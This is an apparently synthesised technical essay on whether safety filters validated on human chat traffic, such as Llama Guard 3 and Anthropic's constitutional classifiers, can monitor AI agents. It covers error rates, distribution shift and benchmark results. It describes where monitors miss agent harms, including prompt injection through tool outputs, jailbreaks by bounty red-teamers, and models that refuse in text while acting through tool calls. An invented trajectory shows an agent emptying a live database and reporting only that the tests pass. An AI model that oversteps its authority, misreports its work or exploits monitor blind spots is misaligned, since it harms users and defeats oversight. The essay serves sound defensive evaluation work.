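# Reusing safety filters validated on human traffic as monitors for AI agents

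## Safety filters, AI agents and what a validation record states

A safety filter is an automatic check that flags, blocks or slows activity judged harmful. Companies that offer AI models built many of their filters for exchanges in which a person types a request, the model answers, and the filter scores the text. Some of these companies now use the same filters to monitor AI agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or an API. Whoever approves that reuse usually has test results from human traffic and must decide how well they apply to agents.

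Suppose a company runs Llama Guard 3 on its customer chat. Llama Guard 3 is a guard model, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card, it caught 93.1% of harmful English responses and wrongly flagged 4.0% of harmless ones. The company then launches a coding agent, puts Llama Guard 3 in front of it and quotes the same two numbers. But on responses that involve tools, the card reports that the model caught 88.4% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 17.6% of harmless ones. That false alarm rate is more than four times as high, even though Meta had trained the model on the two kinds of tool use in the test (web search and code interpreters). Other agent harms are less similar to the training data. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a study of runtime checks on agents, found that Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations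 but only 54% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in an agent's data is meant to redirect the agent. The false alarm rate rose only from 9% to 10%, so someone monitoring that rate alone would have missed the drop in detection.

Safety filters can also make the opposite error and flag harmless content. SC Media reported that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, posted more than 30 complaints in April 2026 about flags on seemingly harmless content, after the company released its Opus 4.7 model with an updated usage-policy classifier. Without the total number of requests checked, these complaints don't give an error rate, but they are evidence from a classifier working in front of a coding agent.

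### How the three types of filter decide

A content classifier takes a piece of text and returns a score. Llama Guard 3 generates a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", and Meta uses the probability that the verdict's first token is "unsafe" as the score. The operator picks a threshold, the score above which the filter acts. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses. Nothing outside the text the operator submits can affect the score.

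A rate limit counts events in a time window and rejects or delays any that exceed a cap. Anthropic's *Rate limits* page lists caps on requests and tokens per minute for each customer organisation, and requests above a cap return an error. The stated aim is to prevent abuse "while minimizing impact on common customer usage patterns", so the caps are based on a view of what customers commonly do. They apply regardless of content, so four thousand requests to probe a network fill the same quota as four thousand requests to summarise invoices.

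An anomaly detector compares behaviour with a baseline, which can be typical user behaviour or the same actor's past behaviour. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the first approach, comparing signs such as sudden spikes in an account's activity with typical account usage. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection service applies the second to agents. It builds a baseline of an agent's normal activity and flags departures from it, such as access to an unfamiliar resource. Both approaches measure how unusual behaviour is, so they will miss a harmful habit that was already present when the baseline was set and flag a legitimate new task that is out of the ordinary.

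### What an agent does and where a filter can sit

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, and treats the tool call as the building block of its behaviour. A tool call is one structured request to run a tool, with its arguments. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's public API. The full record of a run (instructions, tool calls, tool results and messages) is a trajectory. Here is an invented one, in which a user has asked a coding agent to get the billing tests to pass:

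| Step | Agent's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shell: `pytest tests/billing` | One test fails: no connection to the test database |
| 2 | File search: `DB_PASSWORD` | One match, in `deploy/production.env` |
| 3 | Read file: `deploy/production.env` | Address and password of the live database |
| 4 | Shell: `DB_ENV=production pytest tests/billing` | All tests pass; the test set-up has emptied the live invoice table |
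| 5 | Final message: "The billing tests now pass." | Run ends |

Step 4 is an overeager action, meaning a step that an agent takes to finish its task but that goes beyond what the user authorised. Nobody involved is malicious, and every line of the record could appear in a polite conversation between programmers.

A filter can sit at four points in such a run. A filter on the user's request receives only a routine chore. One on tool results receives the password in step 3, which a filter for secrets might catch. One on proposed actions checks the destructive command before the shell runs it, the last point at which a block prevents the damage. A filter on the whole run can check the failed connection, the password and the command together, but if it runs only at the end, it can only report the loss. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *AgentDoG* (2026) takes the last approach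 and judges whether the agent behaved unsafely at any step. The paper notes that earlier guard models such as Llama Guard mainly judge the final message of a conversation, and the final message in the example here is true and harmless.

Chat filters tend to be placed at the start and end of a run. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the developer guide for its agent toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final output. Developers have to attach checks on tool calls separately to each tool. A team that reuses its chat set-up unchanged therefore has no checks on steps 1 to 4.

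Moving the filter inside the agent does not fully solve the problem, because the filter may then receive too little context to detect a harmful action. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* shows developers how to apply one existing guardrail to user input, tool parameters and tool results. In the sample code, the check before a tool call submits each text parameter on its own, without the user's request, the tool's name or the earlier steps. At step 4 the guardrail would receive only `DB_ENV=production pytest tests/billing`, which contains nothing a content filter would be expected to flag. AWS also suggests tool-specific rules, such as allowlists, and a rule that bars production settings from test commands would have stopped the agent.

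### The error measures

Take 10,000 proposed actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter with roughly Llama Guard 3's chat results. The counts come out like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 93 | 7 | 100 |
| Harmless | 396 | 9,504 | 9,900 |
| Total | 489 | 9,511 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the filter catches, here 93 of 100, and the miss rate is the remaining 7%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 396 of 9,900, or 4%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 93 of 489, or 19%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 1%. All of these except the base rate depend on the threshold.

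Meta's card gives a precision of 94.7% for nearly the same recall and false positive rate. The gap comes from the base rate. With recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and base rate $b$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

and solving for $b$ with Meta's three figures gives about 0.43. So some 43% of the responses in Meta's English test set were harmful, which is a sensible way to build a test set and nothing like ordinary traffic. With the tool-use results and a base rate of 1%, precision falls to about 5%, and a reviewer would open some twenty flags to find one real case.

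### Reading a record as a conditional statement

A validation record consists of a filter's measured error rates and the data, labels, threshold and conditions under which they were measured. It supports those rates only for a specific population of cases, unit of judgment (a message, an action, a session or an account), definition of harm, threshold and adversary. If any of these changes, the old rates may still be right, but the record no longer gives a reason to think so.

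*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed public example from Anthropic. It describes a filter that keeps Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations, scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a second classifier also scores the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the filter refuses. The filter refused 0.05% of production traffic and held up well through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break a system.

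The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. A shadow deployment is a trial on live traffic in which the filter's verdicts take no effect. Cunningham and colleagues define the figure as the share of all queries refused. Anthropic's summary of the paper calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false positive rate. This error matters little when harmful queries are rare, because false flags cannot outnumber all flags, so the false positive rate is also at most about 0.05%. Neither rate measures recall, since a filter that never flagged anything would score 0% on both.

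That figure is also an average over everyone who used the model that month, and the paper does not separate agents from people. Suppose agents produced a tenth of the traffic, and the filter flagged 0.4% of their traffic and 0.011% of the rest. The total would still be 0.05%, but the filter would be flagging agent traffic at eight times that rate. The same paper contains evidence that the rate depends on the population. The team set the threshold of an earlier version, a single classifier that judged whole exchanges, so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. On Anthropic's production traffic that version refused 0.038%, so in this case the rate happened to fall.

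Each judgement covers one exchange, a prompt with its response. A flag rate of 0.05% per exchange is negligible for a person who asks three questions, but an agent run with 200 exchanges would meet at least one refusal about 9.5% of the time if the flags were independent. They probably aren't, because successive exchanges in a run share most of their context, and flags would then cluster in fewer runs. The record doesn't show whether this happens. A provider may also be unable to count flags by run, and Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into agent sessions. Another choice is whether to judge the model's text or its actions. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models and found that all of them sometimes refused a harmful request in text while carrying it out through tool calls. Even with system prompts that stressed safety, 219 such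 cases remained. A filter that judged only the text would have recorded each of them as a proper refusal.

In this validation record, harm means help with weapons of mass destruction. Red-teamers worked on eight target questions, all in that field, and a grading model checked how much of the dangerous detail each answer contained. Under this definition, emptying an invoice table counts as a harmless exchange, and a filter would be correct to let it through. The filter may well be excellent at catching help with these weapons, but it has no measured recall on anything a coding agent is likely to do wrong.

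Both headline results, the false-alarm rate and the red-teaming result, depend on the filter's threshold. An operator who gets too many false alarms on a coding agent can raise the threshold, but the red-teamers attacked the filter at the old setting, so their result does not apply to the new one.

The red-teamers were people working for bounties of up to $35,000, with API access, sample questions and grading rubrics. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. One attack qualified as a high-risk vulnerability, meaning it answered more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Nobody found an attack that did so for all eight. Cunningham and colleagues report this as 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, the lowest rate among the four systems they compared. The numerator counts successful strategies, and most attempts are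 drafts of a strategy, so the figure is not a miss rate. The ranking is also weak because it rests on a single success. If attempts were independent, one success in 198,000 would be compatible with anything from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the 0.019 measured for the oldest of the four systems. The closest the paper comes to a miss rate is a test on about 7,000 stored red-team exchanges, where the best probe on its own let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. For that test the team cut contexts at 20,000 tokens, which a long agent run can exceed.

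The system the team built just before the final one shows how much the result depends on who attacks. No bounty hunter found a jailbreak that worked on all of its target questions, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The billing agent differs from both groups because it was not trying to get past a filter and needed only one attempt.

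## Comparing agent traffic with the human traffic behind the record

An evaluator can check whether a record covers a new agent by listing the conditions under which the record was measured and measuring each one again in the agent's logs. The evaluator takes a random sample of runs and saves the text exactly as the filter would receive it, because a filter that receives one argument at a time processes different traffic from one that receives the whole run, even when both monitor the same agent.

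| Condition | From the record | From the agent's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the cases | Product, dates, languages; any overlap with the filter's training data | Agent version, tools and tasks in the sample |
| Format | Shares of prose, code and structured data | Shares of prose, code, JSON, shell commands and tool output |
| Length | Tokens per case, and where the test cut long ones | Tokens the filter receives, early and late in a run |
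| Volume and timing | Events per account and the gaps between them | Calls per user request and per run; gaps within and between requests |
| Author of the text | Share that a person typed | Shares from the user, the agent, its tools and the software around it |
| Unit of judgement | Message, exchange or account | Action, run or both |
| Base rate | Harmful share of the test set and of live traffic | Harmful share of a labelled random sample |
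| Definition of harm | Policy and labelling instructions | Policy for the agent, including overeager actions |

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed list for guard models, which also covers whether the input includes a written policy and how the software lays out its logs. Layout can affect the threshold too. Every public guard model they tested was badly miscalibrated on at least one unfamiliar kind of input, meaning its confidence did not match how often it was right. A score of 0.8 on an agent log may therefore not indicate the same risk as 0.8 in chat.

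### How far the two kinds of traffic differ

The most direct comparison comes from Microsoft's production logs. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, measured Deep Research, an agent that answers a request through repeated model calls and company searches, alongside Enterprise Chat:

| | Enterprise Chat | Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
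| Model calls per user turn | 2.49 | 9.38 |
| Calls that no user started | 59.9% | 89.3% |
| Model calls in the median session | 3 | 13 |
| Model calls in the 99th-percentile session | 52 | 160 |
| Median gap between calls | 7.9 seconds | 8.4 seconds |

In this case, "machine speed" meant that the agent made more calls per request, because it kept going for longer without a person. The gaps between its calls within a session were no shorter, though a user who runs twenty agents at once would send calls much faster. Software had also started most of the calls in the chat column, so a chat product's logs are not necessarily human traffic.

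Agent inputs are long and change during a run. The median Deep Research context grew from about 9,800 tokens on the first call to 68,000 by the thirtieth. For coding agents, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) found in *TraceLab* that the median step carried about 119,000 tokens of history and 875 new ones. A filter applied only to the new text would receive less than 1% of that input, and a test that cut contexts at 20,000 tokens, like that of Cunningham and colleagues, would cover about a sixth of it. Contexts can also shrink. Arya and colleagues found that in 91% of Deep Research sessions with more than one call, at least one call had a shorter context than the call before, and the median drop left 24% of the earlier context. Their logs don't record the cause, but summarising is a plausible one. After such a drop, a limit that the user set at the start may be missing from the filter's input.

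People write little of the text in agent traffic. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected from 43 developers, tool results started an average of 73.6 steps per session and users started 8.9. The medians were 15 and 1, so a few very long sessions raise the averages, and a sample of individual actions will come largely from those sessions. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) gathered 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls from open-source developers for *SWE-chat*, about nine calls per prompt. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions, the agent gave at least one task to a subagent. A model wrote the subagent's instructions, but a filter on requests might treat them as a user's words. In the production traces in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), the harness, which is the software that runs the agent, also inserts context and makes its own model calls.

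Shell commands made up more than 45% of the tool calls in SWE-chat. In *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of 28.5 million tool calls by cloud agents on GitHub, file operations made up 39.9% and shell interaction 37.4%. Some filters lack a suitable format for such input. Fomin (2026) notes in *When Benchmarks Lie* that Meta's Llama Guard and PromptGuard 2 classifiers cannot represent a tool's schema, which defines what the tool does and which arguments it takes.

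The base rate has to be recalculated whenever the unit of judgement changes. Sessions in *AgentLogs* averaged 45.6 tool calls. If 1% of such runs contained one harmful action, the base rate would be 1% per run but about 0.02% per action. Even if a filter kept its recall of 93% and false positive rate of 4%, its precision would fall from 19% when judging runs to 0.5% when judging actions.

Definitions of harm for chat and for agents differ most when no one has asked for anything harmful. Besides harmful content, *AgentDoG* counts unconfirmed or over-privileged actions, omitted steps in a required procedure and wasteful execution as failures. A content policy for chat has no labels for these additional failures. *What Can Be Enforced?* attributes Llama Guard 3's low detection rate on AgentDojo to this mismatch between harmful content and violations of an agent's policy.

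If a filter's test cases come from the same sources as its training data, its record probably overstates how well it does on new human traffic, let alone on agent traffic. Fomin trained classifiers for malicious prompts on 18 datasets and tested them both on unseen cases from datasets used in training and on a dataset left out of training. Accuracy was 1 to 25 percentage points higher on the familiar datasets. In the worst case, it was 94.5% on familiar data and 69.1% on a new dataset.

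### Three kinds of shift and the figures that survive them

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to test a filter and the data it now receives. Which of the old error rates still hold depends on whether the change is in the inputs, the base rate of harmful inputs, or what counts as harmful.

Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the correct label for any given input stays the same. For example, deleting a file does the same damage through a shell command as through a JSON tool call. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) isolated this kind of shift by using a program to rewrite benchmark actions from JSON into Python or shell form. The program then parsed each action back to confirm that the tool and arguments matched the original, so every label still applied. On AgentDojo, the false positive rate of TS-Guard, a guard model trained on JSON actions,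 rose from 7.8% to 29% when the actions became shell commands, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict on every action.

Under covariate shift, the old error rate for each specific type of input still holds, because the filter gives the same verdict on the same text and the text's correct label hasn't changed. Overall recall and the overall false positive rate may change, because they average over a different mix of inputs. A record that breaks its results down by format is therefore much more useful than one that gives only an overall figure.

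Under label shift, the base rate changes, but harmful cases still resemble earlier harmful cases, and harmless cases still resemble earlier harmless ones. Suppose people and agents send similarly worded queries to a database. One in 100 queries from people is harmful, compared with one in 2,000 from agents, which mostly run scheduled reports. A filter's recall and false positive rate stay the same, because recall is measured only on harmful queries and the false positive rate only on harmless ones. Its precision falls because precision also depends on the base rate.

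If label shift is the only change, the flag rate on unlabelled agent traffic reveals the new base rate. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed the general method. For a filter with recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$ it reduces to

$$b = \frac{\text{flag rate} - f}{r - f}$$

If a filter with a recall of 93% and a false positive rate of 4% flags 4.5% of agent queries, the implied base rate of harmful queries is 0.56%. When harm is rare, a small error in the false positive rate can change this estimate substantially. If the true false positive rate were 4.4% instead of 4%, the same flag rate would imply a base rate of 0.11%. A flag rate below the false positive rate gives a negative base rate, which means that the sample is too small or something other than the base rate has changed.

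The same input can also deserve a different label, which is usually called concept shift. For example, `DROP TABLE invoices;` explains a command when a chat assistant writes it in answer to a question about SQL, but it deletes a company's invoices when an agent sends it to a live database. The old recall and false positive rate no longer hold, because some verdicts that were correct in the old test are now errors. The filter's stored scores remain valid, so a team can relabel the old cases under the agent's policy and recompute both rates without rerunning the filter.

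Policy mismatches are common even without agents. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) observe in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that a safety classifier's decisions reflect the policy it learned in training, not the policy of whoever deploys it. They trained a small add-on to predict, from the classifier's internal representations, where its verdict would break the deployer's policy. Correcting those verdicts caught up to 81% of the unsafe content that a classifier had missed, so the representations already held much of the information needed to apply the deployer's policy.

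Giving the filter more context can turn concept shift into covariate shift. If the filter also receives the user's request and the name of the database, the SQL lesson and the live deletion become two different inputs, each with one correct label.

Real agent traffic will usually show all three shifts at once. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) offers separate tests for changes in the inputs, the labels, the inputs given the label and the label given the input. Only the test on inputs can run without labelled agent cases. It makes sense to define harm first, because nobody can measure recall without knowing which cases count as harmful.

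### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

Comparing the inputs requires no labels beyond "human" and "agent". *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes a simple test that applies here. A classifier is trained on half of each sample to tell human inputs from agent inputs, and its accuracy is measured on the other half. If the two samples came from the same distribution, the classifier would be right about half the time. With 500 held-out cases from each side, an accuracy above about 53% is unlikely to be due to chance.

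All steps from one run should go in the same half of the data, since otherwise the classifier may score well by recognising a project's file names. The team should also run the test on two random halves of the human sample, where it should find no difference. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), such a control scored 0.503, where chance is 0.5. Accuracy on the training half is not evidence of a difference. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, split one dataset at random and trained a classifier to tell the parts apart. It reached 94% accuracy on its training cases but was close to chance on the rest.

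With agent traffic, the test will almost certainly find a difference. Fomin could identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, and those datasets differ far less obviously than a chat message and a JSON object. But a detectable difference is weak evidence that the filter got worse, because the test doesn't measure how a particular filter responds to that difference. In the ToolRosetta experiment, any classifier could tell the JSON actions from the shell commands, yet on the same pair of samples one filter's false positive rate nearly quadrupled and another's verdicts did not change.

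Comparing the filter's scores instead of the raw inputs tests the filter more directly, but a difference in scores still doesn't establish that its error rates have changed. Leong monitored a safety classifier's scores for changes, and false alarms rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when harmless traffic came from five sources instead of one. In the main tests, the reference texts were harmless while most of the new ones were harmful, so even a correct alarm could reflect the larger share of harmful texts, which doesn't by itself change recall or the false positive rate.

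The trained classifier can still help choose which cases to label. Rabanser and colleagues suggest ranking the new cases by how confidently it assigns them to the new sample, then labelling the top-ranked cases and checking the filter's verdicts on them. Errors in that group are a reason for concern, but finding none is much weaker evidence about recall. If one action in 100 is harmful, the 100 most agent-like actions may include only one harmful action, and the features that make actions look agent-like, such as curly brackets, may be unrelated to harm.

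### Reweighting the old results

If covariate shift is the only problem, a team can estimate the filter's error on agents from the human test cases by giving more weight to those that resemble agent traffic. Let $\ell(x)$ be 1 if the filter errs on a case and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$E_{\text{agent}}[\ell(x)] = E_{\text{human}}[w(x)\,\ell(x)], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{agent}}(x)}{p_{\text{human}}(x)}$$

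The filter's expected error on agent traffic is its error rate at each input $x$, averaged using the agent frequencies $p_{\text{agent}}(x)$. This equals an average over human traffic in which each case has weight $w(x) = p_{\text{agent}}(x)/p_{\text{human}}(x)$. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) states two conditions for this step. The correct labels for a given input must be the same in human and agent traffic, and $p_{\text{human}}(x)$ must be above zero for every input that occurs in agent traffic, because the weight divides by it.

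Take a record with 1,000 harmful human cases, of which the filter caught 920. Its recall is 92%, with a 95% interval of about 90% to 94%. Now suppose that harmful agent cases are 10% prose, 30% code and 60% tool calls:

| Format | Human cases | Caught | Recall | Agent share | Weight per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 900 | 855 | 95% | 10% | 0.11 |
| Code | 90 | 63 | 70% | 30% | 3.33 |
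| Tool calls | 10 | 2 | 20% | 60% | 60 |

The weight is the agent share divided by the human share, so for tool calls it is 0.60 / 0.01 = 60. The expected recall on agents is

$$0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.60 \times 0.20 = 0.425$$

or 42.5%, less than half of the headline figure, although the filter has not changed at all.

This estimate is much less certain than the old one. The ten tool calls carry 60% of the weight, and each of them counts as much as 540 prose cases. One more catch among the ten would have raised the result by six points. The effective sample size expresses the loss as a number of equally weighted cases:

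$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{37{,}011} \approx 27$$

Maia Polo and Vicente report this as a fraction of the number of cases. With two catches in ten, the exact 95% binomial interval for recall on tool calls runs from 2.5% to 55.6%. If recall on prose and code is held at the measured rates, recall on agent traffic lies between 32% and 64%. A random sample of only 27 harmful agent cases would give an interval of about the same width.

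Even that range depends on two assumptions. The first is that the agent mix describes harmful cases, but the logs show the mix of all actions, most of them harmless. The harmful mix is largely a guess, so it helps to try several. With 30% prose, 40% code and 30% tool calls, the estimate rises to 62.5%. The second assumption is that all tool calls are alike. If the ten human cases were API calls that developers had pasted into a chat, they are weak evidence of how the filter would handle an agent's call to empty a database table.

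Finer categories would help with the second problem but worsen the sample size problem. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding features to the description of an input can never increase the underlying effective sample size, and it usually shrinks. Separating tool calls by tool, target and permission would make the assumption of equal recall more believable, but it would also spread the ten cases over dozens of categories.

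A team can avoid hand-made categories and take the weights from the classifier that tells the samples apart. If $c(x)$ is its probability that an input came from an agent, then

$$w(x) = \frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)} \cdot \frac{n_{\text{human}}}{n_{\text{agent}}}$$

where the second factor corrects for samples of unequal size. This works badly when the samples are too easy to separate. Leong tried a similar weighting on four safety classifiers and capped the weights at both ends to keep them stable. For three of the four, the two samples separated perfectly, every old case received the minimum weight, and the reweighting did nothing. The effective sample size came out at 300 of 300, which looks ideal and here meant failure. After Leong compressed the inputs to 32 dimensions, the figure for Llama Guard fell to about 20 and the weights began to work. Anyone who relies on a high effective sample size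 should therefore check that the weights actually vary.

Reweighting cannot make up for missing human data. Suppose the record had no tool calls, only the 900 prose and 90 code cases. For a tool call, $p_{\text{human}}(x)$ would be zero, so the weight would be undefined, and there would be no measured error to weight. Software that rescales the remaining weights to sum to one would still report a recall of 76% and an effective sample size of 158, both of which look better than the results from the fuller record. Before rescaling, the weights would average 0.4 instead of about 1, which indicates that 60% of the agent cases have no human counterpart. The prose and code results show only that recall on agent traffic is between 30.5%, if the filter misses every harmful tool call, and 90.5%, if it catches them all. Narrowing that range requires collecting and labeling harmful tool calls.

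## Testing content classifiers on agent transcripts

Several research teams have collected harmful tool calls and run chat guards on them. *AgentDoG* has the largest comparison of chat guards on whole trajectories, using a benchmark called ATBench. ATBench has 250 safe and 250 unsafe trajectories, which average 8.97 turns and together draw on 1,575 different tools. A trajectory counts as unsafe if the agent does something unsafe at any step.

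| Monitor | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 16.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 10.8% | 100% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.2% | 80.0% | 0.8% |
| PolyGuard | 87.6% | 68.7% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.6% | 84.7% | 17.6% |
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 95.6% | 90.5% | 10% |

The first five models are guard models for chat. GPT-5.2 is a general model given a short definition of an unsafe action, and AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B is a small guard model that the Shanghai laboratory trained on agent trajectories. The false positive rates can be calculated from the other two columns and the 250 safe cases.

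Llama Guard 3 correctly flagged 17 unsafe trajectories but missed 233 others. A team that checked only the flagged cases would find no errors from this monitor, or from Llama Guard 4 or Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard 3's perfect precision also might not hold in production. Zero false alarms in 250 safe cases is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.2%. If 1% of live runs were harmful, a 1.2% false positive rate would reduce its precision to about 5%.

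Among the chat guards, only PolyGuard had high recall, but it also flagged 100 of the 250 safe trajectories. It still flagged unsafe trajectories at a higher rate than safe ones. NVIDIA's NemoGuard flagged 41% of each group, so its verdicts did not help distinguish unsafe trajectories from safe ones.

### What the ATBench labels can support

The trajectories in ATBench are synthetic. Models planned each one around a chosen source of risk, type of failure and resulting harm, then wrote the dialogue and tool results without an agent carrying out the task. Four models (QwQ, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2) labeled each trajectory safe or unsafe. They agreed on 273, and human annotators checked a fifth of those. Two experts reviewed each of the other 227, and a third settled disagreements.

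GPT-5.2 therefore helped label the benchmark it was tested on. That probably inflates its score, although QwQ also voted on the labels and caught only 28% of the unsafe trajectories. AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B has a different advantage because its training data came from the same pipeline as the benchmark, though with different tools. On ASSE-Safety, a benchmark of unintended harm without an attacker, AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B had a recall of 77.3% and GPT-5.2 had a recall of 74.4%.

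The chat guards also did poorly on ASSE-Safety. Llama Guard 3 caught 24.7% of the unsafe cases and ShieldGemma 9B caught 5.5%, so their misses on ATBench can't be due mainly to its artificial construction. Guards built for agents can miss many unsafe cases too. One of them, ShieldAgent, caught 98.7% of the unsafe records in R-Judge, an older benchmark with shorter runs, but 58.4% of those in ATBench.

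The trajectories in the safe half of ATBench typically contain an attack or another risk that the agent notices and handles properly. These are hard cases for a classifier that reacts to suspicious text, so a false positive rate measured on them is weak evidence of the rate on routine work such as running tests.

### Training a chat guard on several formats

Pham and colleagues tried to make one guard work in every format. They had a model rewrite 1,000 cases from public chat-safety datasets as conversations, single-agent traces and multi-agent traces. They then trained the smallest Qwen3Guard model (0.6 billion parameters) on all versions together.

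Before this training, the guard's F1 score was between 65.5% and 86.0% on eight chat tests and 9.8% on ATBench. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The training raised the ATBench score to 66.4% and lowered chat scores by an average of only 0.35 points. However, a monitor that flags everything can get the same ATBench score. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a later version of ATBench with 1,000 trajectories, 497 of them unsafe. Flagging all 1,000 would give a precision of 49.7%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.4%. The reported score is therefore no evidence that the retrained guard can tell safe trajectories from unsafe ones. Its recall and false positive rate would be needed to show whether it can.

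In the same comparison, GPT-5.2 has an F1 of 66.5% on ATBench, while *AgentDoG* reports 90.7%. AgentDoG's own 4B guard has an F1 of 71.1% in the comparison and 93.0% in *AgentDoG*. Different benchmark versions and different prompts may each explain part of these gaps. "Tested on ATBench" is too vague for a validation record, which should name the version and include the full prompt.

### Which harms the guards notice

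*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a finer breakdown, testing 20 monitors (13 general models and 7 specialised guardrails) on more than 1,000 traces covering 12 types of risk. The researchers started from runs in which a model had completed an ordinary task correctly. A program then edited one step, for example by adding an API key to a weather tool call or planting an instruction in a tool's output. The researchers cut each trace at the edited step, so the monitor had to judge that step before the action took effect.

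The results for Llama Guard 3 depended heavily on the type of risk:

| Risk in the trace | Share flagged by Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|
| User's personal details passed to a tool that has no need of them | 100% |
| API key passed to such a tool | 34.9% |
| Internal system data passed to such a tool | 0% |
| Malicious instruction in a tool's description | 3.4% |
| Malicious instruction in a tool's output | 2.4% |
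| Seven kinds of invented arguments, wrong tools and faulty tool definitions | 0% to 6.3% |

The other open chat guards in this test, three sizes of Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian, also scored best on personal details. Llama Guard 3's policy covers privacy but not missing types in tool definitions. The guard's perfect score may still overstate what it can do. The edit added the user's personal details to the conversation, and the guard may have reacted to the details themselves rather than to the improper transfer. Testing it on traces in which an agent properly passes an address to a delivery service would show whether it can tell the difference.

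Across monitors, performance correlated strongly with skill at handling structured data such as JSON (0.79) and hardly at all with robustness to jailbreaks. The second result matters more to someone with an old validation record, because jailbreak resistance is often the main figure in it. Both estimates are imprecise, though, because there were only twenty monitors. If the team used all of them, the 95% interval around 0.79 is roughly 0.53 to 0.91, and a true correlation of 0.4 with jailbreak robustness could still have produced a measured one near zero.

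Chen and colleagues also found that accuracy did not fall as runs grew longer, and that monitors did somewhat better at later steps. They suggest that a longer record shifts a monitor's attention from the tool definitions to what the agent does. This is encouraging for short function-calling tasks, but much weaker evidence about coding agents, whose inputs are far longer.

### Checking actions instead of text

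General models are also worse at judging actions than text. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models control of a computer and 104 harmful tasks to carry out. Half were requests of the kind people send to chatbots, such as writing fake news, and half required action on the machine, such as disabling a firewall or stealing SSH keys. Four general models used as monitors caught 77% of the malicious tasks on average. All four did worse on the computer tasks than on the chatbot requests.

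In one example, an agent creates a folder and copies a user's pictures into it. When the monitor received only the commands, it passed them. When it also received the agent's reasoning, which mentioned stealth, it flagged the run. Detection generally fell when the team removed the reasoning, but they removed the user's instruction at the same time, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. A monitor that received the commands and the instruction without the reasoning might have done just as well.

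The 77% is a recall figure, although the paper calls it accuracy. The monitors judged only malicious tasks, so a monitor that flagged every task would have scored 100%. Tian and colleagues wrote harmless versions of the computer tasks, with the same structure and difficulty, to find out whether one agent's refusals came from caution or inability. Running the monitors on those versions would have provided the missing false positive rate.

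In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) compared a check on an agent's text with a check on its proposed tool calls. They ran four models on 400 scenarios under each set-up. Without a guard, 10.6% of runs led to an unsafe tool execution. The text check reduced this to 8.1% and the tool-call check to 7.7%, but the difference between the two checks is well within chance (p = 0.744). Neither check helped much, since about three-quarters of the unsafe executions still happened.

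The averages hide a split between agents:

| Agent | No check | Text check | Tool-call check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.0% | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.3 | 16.8% | 14.0% | 13.2% |
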